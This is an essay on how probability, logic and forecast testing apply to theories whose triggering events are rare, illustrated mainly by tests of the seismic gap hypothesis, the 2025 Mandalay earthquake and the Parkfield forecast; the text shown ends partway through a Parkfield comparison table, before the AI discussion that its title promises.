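# How nuclear strategy, finance and seismology judge theories about events that have rarely or never happened, and what this means for claims about AI

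## What it means to grade a theory whose trigger has not occurred

A conditional theory is a claim about what will follow if a stated event occurs. Seismologists hold such theories about faults that have been quiet for centuries, bank regulators about what a crash in house prices would do to lenders, and nuclear strategists about whether a second nuclear strike would follow a first. The usual way to check a theory is to wait and see whether it is right, but these events are rare or have never happened, so the wait may be longer than anyone has. People still have to decide how much to believe the theory in the meantime.

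The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) uses a sentence with the same structure: "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock." Touching the wire is the trigger, and the shock is the prediction. The prediction follows only if several premises all hold, including that the wire is live, the person wears no insulation, and the current has a path through the body. An electrician can check the first premise with a meter without anyone touching the wire.

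A theory that depends on many premises can be doubtful even when each premise is likely. The logician Ernest Adams proved that the improbability of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the improbabilities of its premises. Someone who is 99 percent sure of each of two premises can therefore be at least 98 percent sure of what follows from them. With six premises at 90 percent each, the guaranteed minimum drops to 40 percent, and if the six are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 53 percent.

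Until somebody touches the wire, the theory that it is live is untriggered, and its prediction has neither come true nor failed. If somebody touches the wire and feels nothing, the prediction has failed and the theory is refuted. The two conditions are easy to confuse in argument. Defenders of an untriggered theory often point out that it has never failed, and critics that nothing has ever confirmed it. Both remarks are true of every untriggered theory, so neither can help us tell the sensible ones from the silly ones.

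The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2022), in *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)*, states the general principle that there is no evidence for a claim if little or nothing has been done to rule out the ways it could be false. In her example, a drug company's trial shows no benefit, and the chief executive then has the analysts split the data into subgroups until a benefit appears in one of them. That search would probably have found an apparent benefit even if the drug were useless, but it was at least a poor test of the claim, whereas a theory whose trigger has not occurred has had no test of its prediction at all.

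### When silence is evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change credence, the probability a person gives to a claim. It is easiest to use in odds form:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds compare the probabilities of two rival theories before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if one theory is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. The University of Dundee's *Doping posterior odds* gives an example in which 2 percent of athletes dope, so the prior odds of doping are 1 to 49. A doper is 19 times as likely as a clean athlete to test positive, and multiplying the prior odds by 19 gives posterior odds of 19 to 49. A positive test therefore raises the probability that an athlete dopes from 2 percent to about 28 percent, which means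 the athlete is still probably clean.

Suppose two engineers disagree about a levee. One thinks it is weak and will break if the river reaches five metres, and the other thinks it will hold. They agree on everything else, including a 5 percent chance each year that the river gets that high. A town official starts with odds of 1 to 3 that the levee is weak, a credence of 25 percent. The river then stays below five metres for twenty years. The probability of that is 0.95^20, about 36 percent, whichever engineer is right. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the official's odds stay at 1 to 3, as they would after two hundred such years.

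Now only one assumption changes: the first engineer also believes that logging upstream has raised the yearly chance of a five-metre flood to 10 percent, while the second puts it at 2 percent. Twenty years without such a flood have a probability of about 12 percent on the first view and 67 percent on the second. The likelihood ratio is 0.18, so the odds in favour of the first engineer's combined claims fall to roughly 1 to 16, and the official's credence in them drops from 25 percent to 6 percent.

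The official has learned something about the river but nothing about the levee. A third engineer who predicted a weak levee and rare floods would have done as well over those twenty years as the optimist. The trigger's absence can therefore discredit a forecast of when it will come without affecting the claim about what happens if it does. This also gives someone whose forecast failed an easy escape, because dropping the dates and keeping only the conditional claim returns the likelihood ratio to 1.

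The absence of an event is evidence about the conditional claim itself when rival theories predict different things before the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a five-metre flood, and that when the river stands at three metres, a weak levee would seep four times in five and a sound one only one time in ten. The river reaches three metres and the bank stays dry. That has a probability of 20 percent if the levee is weak and 90 percent if it is sound, so odds of 1 to 3 that it is weak fall to about 1 to 13, or 7 percent. If water had come through, the odds would have risen to 8 to 3, or 73 percent.

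People sometimes mistake the absence of a predicted event for evidence that the theory is right. During the Second World War Earl Warren, then a California official, took the lack of sabotage on the West Coast as a sign that a hidden Fifth Column was biding its time. The essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* replies that saboteurs might well delay, but a lack of sabotage is even more likely if no Fifth Column exists. Even if a real Fifth Column had a 90% chance of committing no sabotage in that period, the lack of sabotage would still count slightly against its existence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9.

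Catastrophes that would leave nobody to notice them raise a harder dispute. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued that Earth's survival for 4.6 billion years cannot by itself rule out even a universe in which a typical neighbourhood is sterilised every thousand years, because observers can only find themselves in places that have survived. Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues against discounting the survival record in this way. An earthquake, a bank panic or a single nuclear detonation leaves plenty of witnesses, so the dispute can be set aside for those triggers.

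Mayo's more damaging complaint is about likelihood ratios themselves. They only compare theories, so a theory can beat its rival and still be poor. One white swan is impossible if all swans are black and quite probable if 90 percent are white, yet it would be foolish to treat one bird as good evidence for the 90 percent. Worse, someone can always propose a rival after the fact that fits the data perfectly, namely that things had to turn out just as they did. Mayo (2025) makes a similar objection to Bayes factors, the Bayesian relatives of the likelihood ratio. They can indicate strong evidence for a claim when hardly anyone has looked for its flaws, partly because they ignore how the data were selected and partly because the two hypotheses need not cover all the possibilities. Noah van Dongen, Jan Sprenger and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers reply that severity belongs in the choice of which hypotheses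 to test. That seems right as far as it goes, but the result then depends heavily on that choice. The levee might hold at five metres and slump two days later as the water drains, and neither engineer's theory allows for that. A likelihood ratio is therefore only as informative as the list of rival theories, and that list is most useful if somebody wrote it down before the data came in.

### Why logic gives an untriggered theory no credit

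Textbook logic treats "if A then B" as false only when A is true and B is false, so the sentence counts as true whenever A is false. This reading is called the material conditional, and *The Logic of Conditionals*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces complaints about its oddities to C. I. Lewis in 1912. In a year when the river never reached five metres, the rule counts both "if the river reached five metres, the levee broke" and "if the river reached five metres, the levee held" as true. It therefore can't help us choose between an engineer who expects the levee to break at that height and one who expects it to hold.

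The entry on indicative conditionals has an example that shows how large the distortion can be. A speaker is 90 percent sure that Sue will not get a job offer, and thinks it only 10 percent likely that she would decline one. Read as a material conditional, "if Sue gets the offer, she will decline it" has a probability of 91 percent, made up of 90 points for the cases with no offer and one point for the cases in which she gets an offer and declines it. The sensible answer is 10 percent. Following a suggestion by Frank Ramsey, the entry takes belief in "B if A" to be the probability of A and B together divided by the probability of A, here 1 percent over 10 percent. Cases without the trigger are excluded, much as a bet on a horse is called off if the horse does not run. The distortion grows as the trigger becomes rarer. If the chance of a flood is one in a thousand, the material conditional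 gives at least 99.9 percent to any prediction about what will happen if it floods, however absurd.

Frege wanted the material conditional for mathematics, where it does little harm, and *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) attributes its apparent faults to misapplication and misreading. Even if that is right, it is a misapplication of this kind to count in a theory's favour the years when its trigger did not occur.

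Evidence can still bear on a claim whose trigger has not occurred. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a man is told that he will get hurt if he goes into a building. He looks sceptical but stays outside, and the roof falls in. The collapse shows that the warning was a good one, even though he never went in.

### Tests and scores

Forecasters have stricter methods for theories whose triggers occur occasionally. A prospective test uses only events that happen after the forecaster has fixed and published the forecast. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting*, call it the gold standard, since nobody can tailor a model to earthquakes that have not happened yet. One of their sample forecasts is a 30 percent chance of a magnitude 6 or larger earthquake in the Los Angeles region within ten years. The drawback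 is that a prospective test of this forecast takes ten years.

A backtest is quicker because it tries a model on events that happened before anyone built or applied it. The risk is that the modeller knew, or half knew, the answers. Some seismologists reduce this risk, without removing it, by fitting a model to data up to a cut-off date and then "forecasting" the known years after it. A model's success on old data also needs to be compared with a rival model's. Zhang and colleagues recount how a neural network with 13,000 parameters, published in *Nature*, seemed to forecast where aftershocks would occur until Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched its performance with a two-parameter model.

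Banks use "backtest" differently. Under the rules that the Bank for International Settlements in Basel publishes for supervisors, a backtest compares 250 of a bank's daily loss forecasts with the actual results. Because the bank makes each forecast beforehand, this is a prospective test in the sense used here. Up to four days with losses worse than forecast put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in amber, and ten or more in red, where capital requirements rise most. The justification given for the amber zone is in effect a likelihood ratio, since an accurate model can land there but an inaccurate one is more likely to.

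A theory has to predict better than a simple alternative, called its null hypothesis. In seismology, this is often a Poisson process, which assumes that earthquakes occur at random with a constant average rate. If a region averages one large earthquake every 50 years, the null hypothesis gives an 18 percent chance of at least one in the next ten years. Many researchers skip the comparison or choose a weak alternative. In a survey of 141 papers on earthquake forecasting with AI, Zhang and colleagues found that only about two thirds compared their model with any baseline.

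Forecasters use scoring rules to turn such a contest into a number. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace it back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits. If the Los Angeles earthquake happens, the 30 percent forecast scores −1.74 and the 18 percent null hypothesis scores −2.46, a gain of 0.73 bits for the forecast. If the ten years pass without the earthquake, the forecast scores 0.23 bits less than the null hypothesis. These differences are the logarithms of the likelihood ratios that Bayes' rule uses to update the odds between the two hypotheses.

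Forecasters also get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe, a property that statisticians call strict propriety. A forecaster who believes 30 percent can expect to average −0.88 by reporting it, against −1.00 for reporting 50 percent and −1.10 for reporting 10 percent. Other strictly proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters in different orders. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) favours the logarithmic rule because it is the only local one, meaning that the score depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. But all these rules need an outcome, so a forecast of what the levee will do at five metres cannot be scored until the river reaches that height.

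Until the trigger occurs, people rely on substitute evidence. Seismologists watch many similar faults at once, because an earthquake that is rare on any one fault happens on one of them every few years. They also study smaller earthquakes, which are common, and assume that large ones behave in the same way. Economists check whether a modern measure would have identified the banks that failed in past panics. Sometimes researchers can test one of a theory's premises on its own. Regulators simulate the trigger with equations, and war gamers simulate it with people around a table. When there is little other evidence, people ask experts for a probability.

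## The seismic gap hypothesis

A seismic gap is a stretch of fault that has gone much longer than its neighbours without a large earthquake. According to the seismic gap hypothesis, the next large earthquake is most likely to occur in one of these gaps. Seismologists have used the idea since the 1960s to choose where to put instruments and, in places such as California, to estimate hazard.

### From plate motion to a forecast

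Tectonic plates move past or beneath one another at a few centimetres a year. Between large earthquakes, friction locks much of the boundary, so the rock on either side bends and stores strain. Eventually the stress exceeds what friction can hold, the fault slips by several metres within a minute or two, and the rock springs back. Harry Reid proposed this account, known as elastic rebound, after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906. Lay and Nishenko (2022), in *Updated concepts of seismic gaps and asperities to assess great earthquake hazard*, apply it to a part of northern Chile that last broke in 1877. Plate motion there adds about 55 millimetres of unreleased slip a year, so roughly 8 metres may have built up since then, enough for an earthquake of magnitude 8.4.

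Elastic rebound alone isn't enough to predict which stretch of a fault will break next. In *Seismic gaps and earthquakes*, Rong, Jackson and Kagan (2003) accept elastic rebound but reject the gap hypothesis. They point out that Reid speculated in 1910 about predicting earthquake times, but left this out of his 1911 paper. A forecast based on stored strain requires several more premises. Most of the plate motion must occur in large earthquakes rather than in small ones or in slow, silent creep. A large earthquake must release most of the strain on its stretch, leaving it fairly safe for decades. And the stretches must have stable ends, so that neighbouring ruptures meet without overlapping much.

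If the ends of a gap are stable, its length also indicates how big its earthquake will be. The hypothesis therefore makes two claims. The first, about place, is that quiet stretches are more likely to break than recently broken ones. The second, about size, is that when a gap breaks, the rupture will roughly fill it and stop. The claim about size is a conditional theory whose trigger is the gap's next large earthquake.

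### Why one gap is not enough

A single gap can stay quiet for longer than a seismologist's career. Suppose one forecaster gives a zone an 18 percent chance of a large earthquake in the next ten years, and a rival gives it 3 percent. If the ten years pass quietly, the likelihood ratio is 0.82 to 0.97, or about 0.85, which should hardly change anyone's mind. With a hundred such zones, the forecaster expects about 18 earthquakes and the rival about three, so ten years is plenty of time to tell the two forecasts apart.

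Rong and colleagues say they tested the hypothesis on the whole Pacific Rim because relevant earthquakes in California alone are too infrequent. Pooling the zones assumes that the same theory applies to all of them, and somebody who studies one fault closely may well believe that it behaves more regularly than most. Rong and colleagues reply that if the hypothesis fails for the Pacific as a whole, anyone who wants to use it for a smaller region has to justify doing so.

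### The map of 1979

*Seismic gaps and plate tectonics* (McCann, Nishenko and colleagues, 1979) included a map that made such a test possible. The map divided the plate boundaries around the Pacific into zones, 125 by Rong and colleagues' count, and coloured them by their potential for large earthquakes, from red (highest) through orange to green (lowest). Three other colours marked places with a poor historical record, an unusual direction of plate motion or no known great earthquakes. The paper gave caveats, among them that some plate boundaries seem to produce almost no large earthquakes.

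In *Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, Kagan and Jackson (1991) compared the map with the next ten years of earthquakes, which included more than 40 of magnitude 7 or above. They rejected the hypothesis with high confidence. Places with recent earthquakes were more dangerous than usual, and places that had been quiet for decades mostly stayed quiet. They saw no conflict between this result and plate tectonics, which determines only the long-run average rate of slip and allows earthquakes to cluster.

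Stuart Nishenko and Lynn Sykes, two of the map's makers, objected in 1993 to how the critics had read the forecast and chosen the earthquakes. They suggested that it was meant for magnitude 7.5 and above. Rong and colleagues later repeated the test with twenty years of data and with both thresholds. For magnitude 7 and above, averaged over three ways of measuring magnitude, they found:

| Zone colour in 1979 | Number of zones | Zones with at least one large earthquake | Large earthquakes per zone |
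|---|---|---|---|
| Red (highest potential) | 17 | 28% | 0.39 |
| Orange | 34 | 52% | 1.15 |
| Green (lowest potential) | 36 | 44% | 1.13 |

Red zones filled least often, even though they were somewhat larger on average. The map only ranked the zones, so Rong and colleagues had to choose numbers to test it. They assumed that red zones were one and a half times as likely to fill as orange and green zones, about 48 percent of which had filled. At most 5 of the 17 red zones had filled, and under that assumption the probability of so few was about 3 in 10,000. With a magnitude threshold of 7.5, the probability is 2 percent, which is still evidence against the map, but weaker.

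The opposite claim, that gaps are safer than other places, has less support. When Rong and colleagues counted filled zones, the differences between the colours were small enough to be due to chance. Red zones were significantly quieter only in the count of all earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more.

A long period without a large earthquake can mean that a fault is storing strain, that it rarely breaks, or that it creeps instead. If a fault has had no large earthquake in two centuries, its usual rate is probably low, which is evidence against the conclusion that one is due.

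### Nishenko's probabilities

Nishenko then put numbers on the hypothesis, as the critics wanted. He gave each of about 100 zones around the Pacific a "characteristic" magnitude, on the theory that each stretch of fault tends to produce similar large earthquakes again and again. He then published the probability of an earthquake of that size in each zone within 5, 10 and 20 years from the start of 1989, based on the time since the last such earthquake and the average time between them. The ten-year probabilities ranged from under 1 percent to 93 percent.

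Giving every zone a probability allows two useful tests. The number test adds up the probabilities to get the expected number of filled zones (those with at least one qualifying earthquake) and compares it with the actual number. Kagan and Jackson (1995), in *New Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, ran this test after five years. Nishenko's probabilities added up to 9.2 filled zones, but only two had filled, a shortfall too large to explain by chance at the 99 percent level.

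Rong and colleagues repeated the test after ten years, on 98 zones. The expected number of filled zones was 17.5, and the actual number was 5. To see whether chance could explain the difference, they simulated the decade 100,000 times, filling each zone at random with its forecast probability. Almost none of the simulations had so few filled zones.

Their null hypothesis was a Poisson process. They estimated each zone's rate from earthquakes between 1977 and 1988, using the Gutenberg-Richter relation, the standard rule for how much rarer large earthquakes are than small ones. The resulting probabilities added up to an expected 3.3 filled zones, close enough to the 5 observed for the null hypothesis to pass the test.

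A forecast can get the total right and still put the earthquakes in the wrong places, so the likelihood ratio test goes zone by zone. If a zone fills, the score gains the logarithm of Nishenko's probability divided by the null probability. If it stays quiet, the score gains the logarithm of the same ratio for the two probabilities of staying quiet. Three zones show how this works:

- A zone in the Aleutian Islands had a 72 percent chance according to Nishenko and 9 percent under the null hypothesis. It filled in 1996, which multiplied the odds in Nishenko's favour by about 8.
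- A zone in the southwest Pacific had 80 percent against 3 percent and stayed quiet, which cut his odds to about a fifth.
- A zone in the Kuril Islands had less than 1 percent, entered as 0.5, against 7 percent. It filled in 1995, which cut his odds to about a fifteenth.

Over all 98 zones, the score was −16 with one earthquake catalogue and −11 with another. Each catalogue listed five qualifying earthquakes, but not the same five. The scores are natural logarithms of likelihood ratios, so −16 means a ratio of about nine million to one in favour of the null hypothesis, and −11 means about 60,000 to one. By Bayes' rule, someone who first thought Nishenko's forecast a thousand times more probable than the null hypothesis should, given the first catalogue, now think it about nine thousand times less probable.

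### Lowering the threshold

Nishenko hadn't said exactly how an earthquake's size should compare with the characteristic magnitude, which was itself an estimate, so a slightly smaller earthquake might reasonably count as a success. Rong and colleagues repeated the tests, accepting earthquakes up to half a magnitude unit below the characteristic magnitude.

| | At the characteristic magnitude | Half a magnitude lower |
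|---|---|---|
| Expected from Nishenko's probabilities | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Expected under the null hypothesis | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| Observed in the two catalogues | 5 and 5 | 13 and 12 |
| Nishenko's forecast, number test | fails | passes |
| Nishenko's forecast, likelihood ratio test | fails | fails |
| Null hypothesis, both tests | passes | passes |

The lower threshold fixes the total, but the probabilities were still too extreme. Ten zones had ten-year probabilities above 50 percent, which added up to an expected 6.5 filled zones. Only three of them filled in either catalogue, even at the lower threshold. Four of the twelve qualifying earthquakes in the second catalogue struck zones that Nishenko had rated at 1 percent or less. Kagan and Jackson had found the same pattern in 1995, when the forecast failed the number test, the likelihood ratio test or both at every threshold they tried.

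One result weakly favours Nishenko. With the second catalogue and the original threshold, his forecast lost by less than it did in about 97 percent of the decades simulated from the null hypothesis. His ranking of the zones may therefore have contained some information, even though the probabilities were far too confident. The other catalogue shows little sign of this.

The null hypothesis isn't right either. At the lower threshold, it failed a further test, which measured how probable the exact pattern of filled zones was. Rong and colleagues say its success doesn't prove it, because large earthquakes cluster in time more than a constant rate allows. In earlier work, Kagan and Jackson found that the most common interval between pairs of nearby large earthquakes was close to zero. This counts against the gap hypothesis, which implies that the period just after a large earthquake is the safest.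 It also makes public advice based on the hypothesis risky, since people may relax at the wrong time.

A later test in Mexico had a similar result. *A Test of the Earthquake Gap Hypothesis in Mexico* (2023) examines a forecast that Nishenko and a colleague published in 1987. Over twenty years, no qualifying earthquake struck any of the four segments with a forecast probability of 70 percent or more. If the segments are independent, the chance of that outcome under the forecast was less than 1 percent. An earthquake of magnitude 8.0 struck a segment with a forecast probability below 16 percent, and a forecast that placed earthquakes at random along the coast would have performed better. Since the two forecasts share an author and a method, the Mexican result is stronger evidence against that method than against gap theories in general.

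### What exactly failed

Kagan and Jackson traced the excess of predicted earthquakes to three causes, two of which are errors in estimating rates that could be corrected without giving up the hypothesis. Nishenko made forecasts for some zones because they had had two or more large earthquakes in recent centuries, which favors zones that happened to be unusually active in that period. He also calculated rates without counting the time before the first known earthquake and after the last. For a record from 1800 to 1989 with earthquakes in 1900 and 1940, his method gives one every 40 years, but two in 189 years is about one every 95.

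The third, more fundamental cause is Nishenko's assumption that characteristic earthquakes of one size release all the slip in a zone. In fact, smaller and larger earthquakes release much of it. The sizes of the earthquakes in his zones followed the ordinary Gutenberg-Richter relation, with no sign of a favoured size.

Defenders of the hypothesis have largely accepted this and blame the failure on how people defined the segments. In the mid-1990s four earthquakes of around magnitude 8, including the Kuril earthquake that counted heavily against Nishenko's forecast, struck places where even larger ones had occurred only 10 to 30 years before. Susan Schwartz, a seismologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC), examined where the faults had slipped. UCSC's *Recent Quakes Don't Appear To Violate Seismic Gap Hypothesis* reports that in three of the four cases she found the new earthquake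 broke patches that had moved little in the earlier one. In her view these were small gaps inside a zone considered filled. She also concluded that there is no "characteristic" earthquake to identify from one cycle to the next, and that needing such detailed knowledge of past slip may make the hypothesis hard to apply meaningfully.

Her explanation is physically reasonable and may be correct, but she gave it after the earthquakes had happened. It would help a forecaster only if somebody mapped the patches that slipped little and marked them as dangerous beforehand.

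Lay and Nishenko make the fullest recent case for gaps. Between 2001 and 2016, six earthquakes of magnitude 7.8 or more struck the west coast of South America, each in a place that seismologists had already identified as a gap and where 74 to 261 years had passed since the last large earthquake. Vigny (2024) likewise counts the three in Chile as support for the classic theory. Lay and Nishenko argue that earlier tests were flawed because they included smaller earthquakes, which can break separate patches side by side, and relied on poor information about the great earthquakes of past centuries. They abandon fixed segments and instead describe a plate boundary as having firmly stuck patches, called asperities, that sometimes fail alone and sometimes together. This makes the size and timing of the next earthquake highly uncertain, so only its likely location can be anticipated.

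How strongly six successes out of six support the hypothesis depends on how much of the coast counted as a gap. If 70 percent of it did, six earthquakes at random locations would all fall in gaps about 12 percent of the time. If 30 percent did, they would do so less than one time in a thousand. Lay and Nishenko don't compare the six successes with the gaps that had no large earthquake, and they mention an earthquake of magnitude 7.6 in 2016 in a part of Chile where little strain should have built up. *Characteristic earthquakes and seismic gaps* (Jackson and Kagan, 2011) objects more generally that although many large earthquakes have occurred in gaps seismologists had already identified, many others have occurred elsewhere.

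They also complain that nobody has stated the modified versions of the theory in a rigorously testable way. Kagan, Jackson and Geller (2012), in *Characteristic earthquake model, 1884–2011, R.I.P.*, give Nishenko "enormous credit" for stating the original that way. They ask the theory's supporters either to give up or to publish another explicit forecast, for a region large enough to produce 15 to 20 relevant earthquakes within a few years. Lay and Nishenko name four stretches of coast to watch, with possible magnitudes for three, but they give no probabilities or dates, so an earthquake in northern Chile next year would look like a success for them, while thirty years without one wouldn't count as a failure.

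The critics are right about the forecasts, though a weaker form of the theory could still be true. *Including stress relaxation in point-process model for seismic occurrence* (2023) describes a simulated fault, made of blocks and springs, on which earthquakes are most frequent just after a large one, but the large ones usually occur in gaps. Both can happen because aftershocks cluster around a recent rupture while strain continues to build elsewhere. A forecast that uses both patterns might be more accurate than one that assumes a constant rate. To show that it is, forecasters would have to publish probabilities in advance and compare them with the earthquakes that follow.

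### Mandalay, 28 March 2025

The Sagaing Fault runs north to south through Myanmar for more than 1,200 kilometres. Large earthquakes broke several parts of it in the twentieth century, but a stretch of about 220 kilometres south of Mandalay had been quiet since 1839. Seismologists had known of this gap for years before it broke on 28 March 2025, in a magnitude 7.7 earthquake that killed more than 5,000 people.

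Li, Jónsson and colleagues (2025), in *Seismic gap breached by the 2025 Mw 7.7 Mandalay (Myanmar) earthquake*, reconstructed the rupture from satellite images and seismic records. The rupture started near the northern end of the gap and ran about 60 kilometres north and 400 kilometres south, through the whole gap and about 160 kilometres beyond its southern edge. It was about 460 kilometres long and took about 90 seconds. Other teams put the length somewhat higher, including Goldberg, Yeck and colleagues (2025), who measured 475 kilometres in *Ultralong, supershear rupture of the 2025 Mw 7.7 Mandalay earthquake*. That is more than twice the length the usual formulas give for an earthquake of that magnitude.

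The earthquake supports the claim about place because it ruptured a known gap. The amount of slip also fits elastic rebound. Li and colleagues cite rates of 11 to 24 millimetres a year for the fault, which add up to between 2.0 and 4.5 metres over 186 years. Antoine, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Mw7.7 Mandalay, Myanmar, earthquake reveals complex earthquake cycle with clustering*, found an average slip of 3.3 metres.

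The rupture was more than twice as long as the gap, which counts against the claim about size. Anyone who had used the gap's length to plan for the earthquake would have thought that people well to the south were outside the rupture. Part of the extra length was on a section near the capital, Nay Pyi Taw, that had a magnitude 6.8 earthquake in 2003. Farther south, the rupture extended into a section that had broken in 1930. A defender can reply that this section was nearly due as well, because Li and colleagues cite an estimated interval of 90 to 115 years between earthquakes there, and 95 had passed. Thorne Lay cautions in the Seismological Society of America's *First Analyses of Myanmar Earthquake Conclude Fault Ruptured at Supershear Velocity* that nobody knows exactly where the 1930 earthquake broke the fault or how far the fault slipped, so the amount of overlap is uncertain.

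Simulations by Li and colleagues suggest why the gap was a poor guide to the rupture's length. They placed a weakly stressed section at the gap's southern edge, where a rupture would tend to run out of energy, then widened it and lowered its stress. Ruptures crossed this section when it was 9, 11 and 23 kilometres wide, and stopped when it was 33 kilometres wide and carried even less stress. In one set of runs, a rupture that started 213 kilometres from the section crossed it, but ruptures that started 121 or 66 kilometres away did not. The same gap could therefore have produced an earthquake that stopped at its edge or one that ran far past it, depending on a starting point that nobody could have known beforehand. Li and colleagues warn that a rupture in the Marmara Sea gap near Istanbul might also extend beyond the gap's ends.

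The 2004 Sumatra earthquake and the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan had each already run through several supposed segment boundaries, and Kagan and colleagues thought those two cases should have been enough to refute the idea. The claim about size is the easier one to refute with single earthquakes, because each rupture either stops near the edge of its gap or doesn't.

The claim about place is probabilistic, and one success can't outweigh the pooled tests. If a gap forecaster had given the Mandalay stretch a 50 percent chance over some period and the null hypothesis had given it 5 percent, the earthquake would have a likelihood ratio of 10 in the forecaster's favour. On the worse of the two catalogues, the likelihood ratio against Nishenko's forecast is about nine million to one, so it would take roughly seven such successes in a row to cancel that out. That ratio doesn't apply to a looser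 version of the theory, but neither does the ratio of 10 unless somebody gave the probability beforehand. People also noticed the Mandalay gap because it broke, while the gaps that stayed quiet in 2025 made no news. Judging how much the earthquake adds to the evidence would take a list of all the gaps seismologists had named before it, including those where nothing has happened.

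## The Parkfield earthquake forecast

Even if tests on a hundred zones refute a general theory, an exceptional fault might still produce earthquakes at regular intervals. In the 1980s the best candidate was the stretch of California's San Andreas Fault at Parkfield, a tiny town about halfway between San Francisco and Los Angeles. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Bakun and Lindh, 1985) forecast that the next would come before 1993. The US Geological Survey (USGS), where Bakun and Lindh worked, set up a dense network of instruments around the town to record it.

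The Parkfield forecast combined a date for the next magnitude 6 earthquake with a theory of what that earthquake would be like, whenever it came. The theory was that it would repeat the earlier ones, breaking the same section of fault in the same direction, at about the same size, and perhaps after a similar foreshock. The date had proved wrong by 1993, but the theory could not be tested until the earthquake happened on 28 September 2004.

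### Five dates out of six

Steady creep on the fault is a physical reason to expect regular earthquakes at Parkfield. The fault creeps northwest of the town, where it has no large earthquakes, and has stayed locked to the southeast since a great earthquake in 1857. The creep loads the roughly 25 kilometres in between at a nearly constant rate. Earthquakes there came 21.9 years apart on average, but the individual intervals were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years.

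Bakun and Lindh first considered the time-predictable model, in which a larger slip means a longer wait for the next earthquake. It didn't fit, because the slips in 1922 and 1934 were about equal but the waits after them were 12 and 32 years. But the two waits add up to 44 years, twice the average interval. If the 1934 earthquake had come in 1944, all five intervals would have been nearly the same.

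They therefore treated the 1934 earthquake as having come early. In their model, stress rises at a constant rate until it reaches a fixed limit and the fault breaks, and each earthquake relieves the same amount of stress. A nearby shock can occasionally set off the earthquake before the limit is reached, but nothing can delay it beyond that point. They suggested that a magnitude 5.0 shock about 3 kilometres away had set off the 1934 earthquake 55 hours later. They admitted that they couldn't explain why this had happened only in 1934, and a similar shock in 1975 had not set off an earthquake.

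To get the date, they numbered the earthquakes from 1 to 6, left out number 5 and fitted a straight line to the rest:

year = 21.7 × number + 1836.2

The line passes within about a year and a half of all five dates. For the seventh earthquake it gives 1988.0, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.2 years either side. Most of that precision came from leaving out the 1934 earthquake. With all six dates, the same calculation gives 1983, plus or minus about 17 years, so the forecast window would have lasted until 2000.

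Savage (1991), in *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, called the explanation of 1934 ad hoc and put the chance of an earthquake between 1985 and 1993 at about 60 percent, give or take 20. In a note at the end of their own paper, Bakun and Lindh warned that the confidence interval meant very little with so few earthquakes, and cited another analysis that gave 67 percent by the spring of 1993. A Poisson process with the same average rate gave 31 percent, but people remembered the 95 percent figure.

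### The window closes

The official window closed on 31 December 1992 without the earthquake, which refuted the claim about timing. Savage (1993) argued in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* that the claim had failed earlier. Everyone knew in 1985 that the earthquake hadn't happened yet, so in his view the whole 5 percent chance of a miss should have been assigned to dates after the window, which would then have ended in October 1991.

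How strongly the quiet window counts against the forecast depends on whether the forecast meant a 95 percent probability of an earthquake or the 67 percent in the note. At 95 percent, a quiet window had a probability of 5 percent, compared with 69 percent under the Poisson process. The likelihood ratio is then 0.07, which is a severe failure for the forecast. At 67 percent, the ratio is 0.48, which only roughly halves the odds in the forecast's favor.

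Some researchers suggested that a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in 1983 at Coalinga, 40 kilometres away, had delayed the one at Parkfield. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, put the possible delay at a few years at most, which is too short to explain the forecast's failure. The fault was not short of strain either. Roeloffs and Langbein (1994), in *The Earthquake Prediction Experiment at Parkfield, California*, reported that in models using the preferred slip rate, the fault had stored enough strain by 1986 to repeat the 1966 earthquake. They pointed out that stored strain is necessary for an earthquake but doesn't guarantee one.

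None of this tested whether the next earthquake would resemble the last. The closest thing to a test came in October 1992, when a magnitude 4.7 shock struck near the expected starting point. Under the experiment's rules, this counted as a potential foreshock, so scientists told the state there was a 37 percent chance of the magnitude 6 earthquake within 72 hours. The earthquake didn't come, but one false alarm is very weak evidence against a probability of 37 percent, since such alarms should be false 63 percent of the time.

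Seismologists could also check one of the theory's premises before the predicted earthquake happened. Bakun and Lindh had thought that a bend in the fault at one end of the section and a sideways step at the other controlled how far the rupture could spread. Roeloffs and Langbein reported that more precise locations of small earthquakes showed neither the bend nor the step at the depths where earthquakes start. This removed a reason for expecting the rupture to stay within the section, but didn't show that the rupture would spread further.

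### What happened in 2004

The magnitude 6.0 earthquake of 28 September 2004 caused little damage and no injuries. Langbein, Borcherdt and colleagues (2005), in *Preliminary report on the 28 September 2004, M 6.0 Parkfield, California earthquake*, found that it started beneath Gold Hill, near the southeastern end of the section, and ruptured northwest to Middle Mountain. Bakun and Lindh had expected a rupture in the opposite direction. *Comparison with the forecast*, from the California Integrated Seismic Network (CISN), covers most of the features below. The USGS runs CISN with state agencies and two universities.

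| Feature | Forecast or earlier pattern | 2004 earthquake | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Before 1993 | Almost 12 years after the window closed | No |
| Place | The section that broke in 1966 | Same section | Yes |
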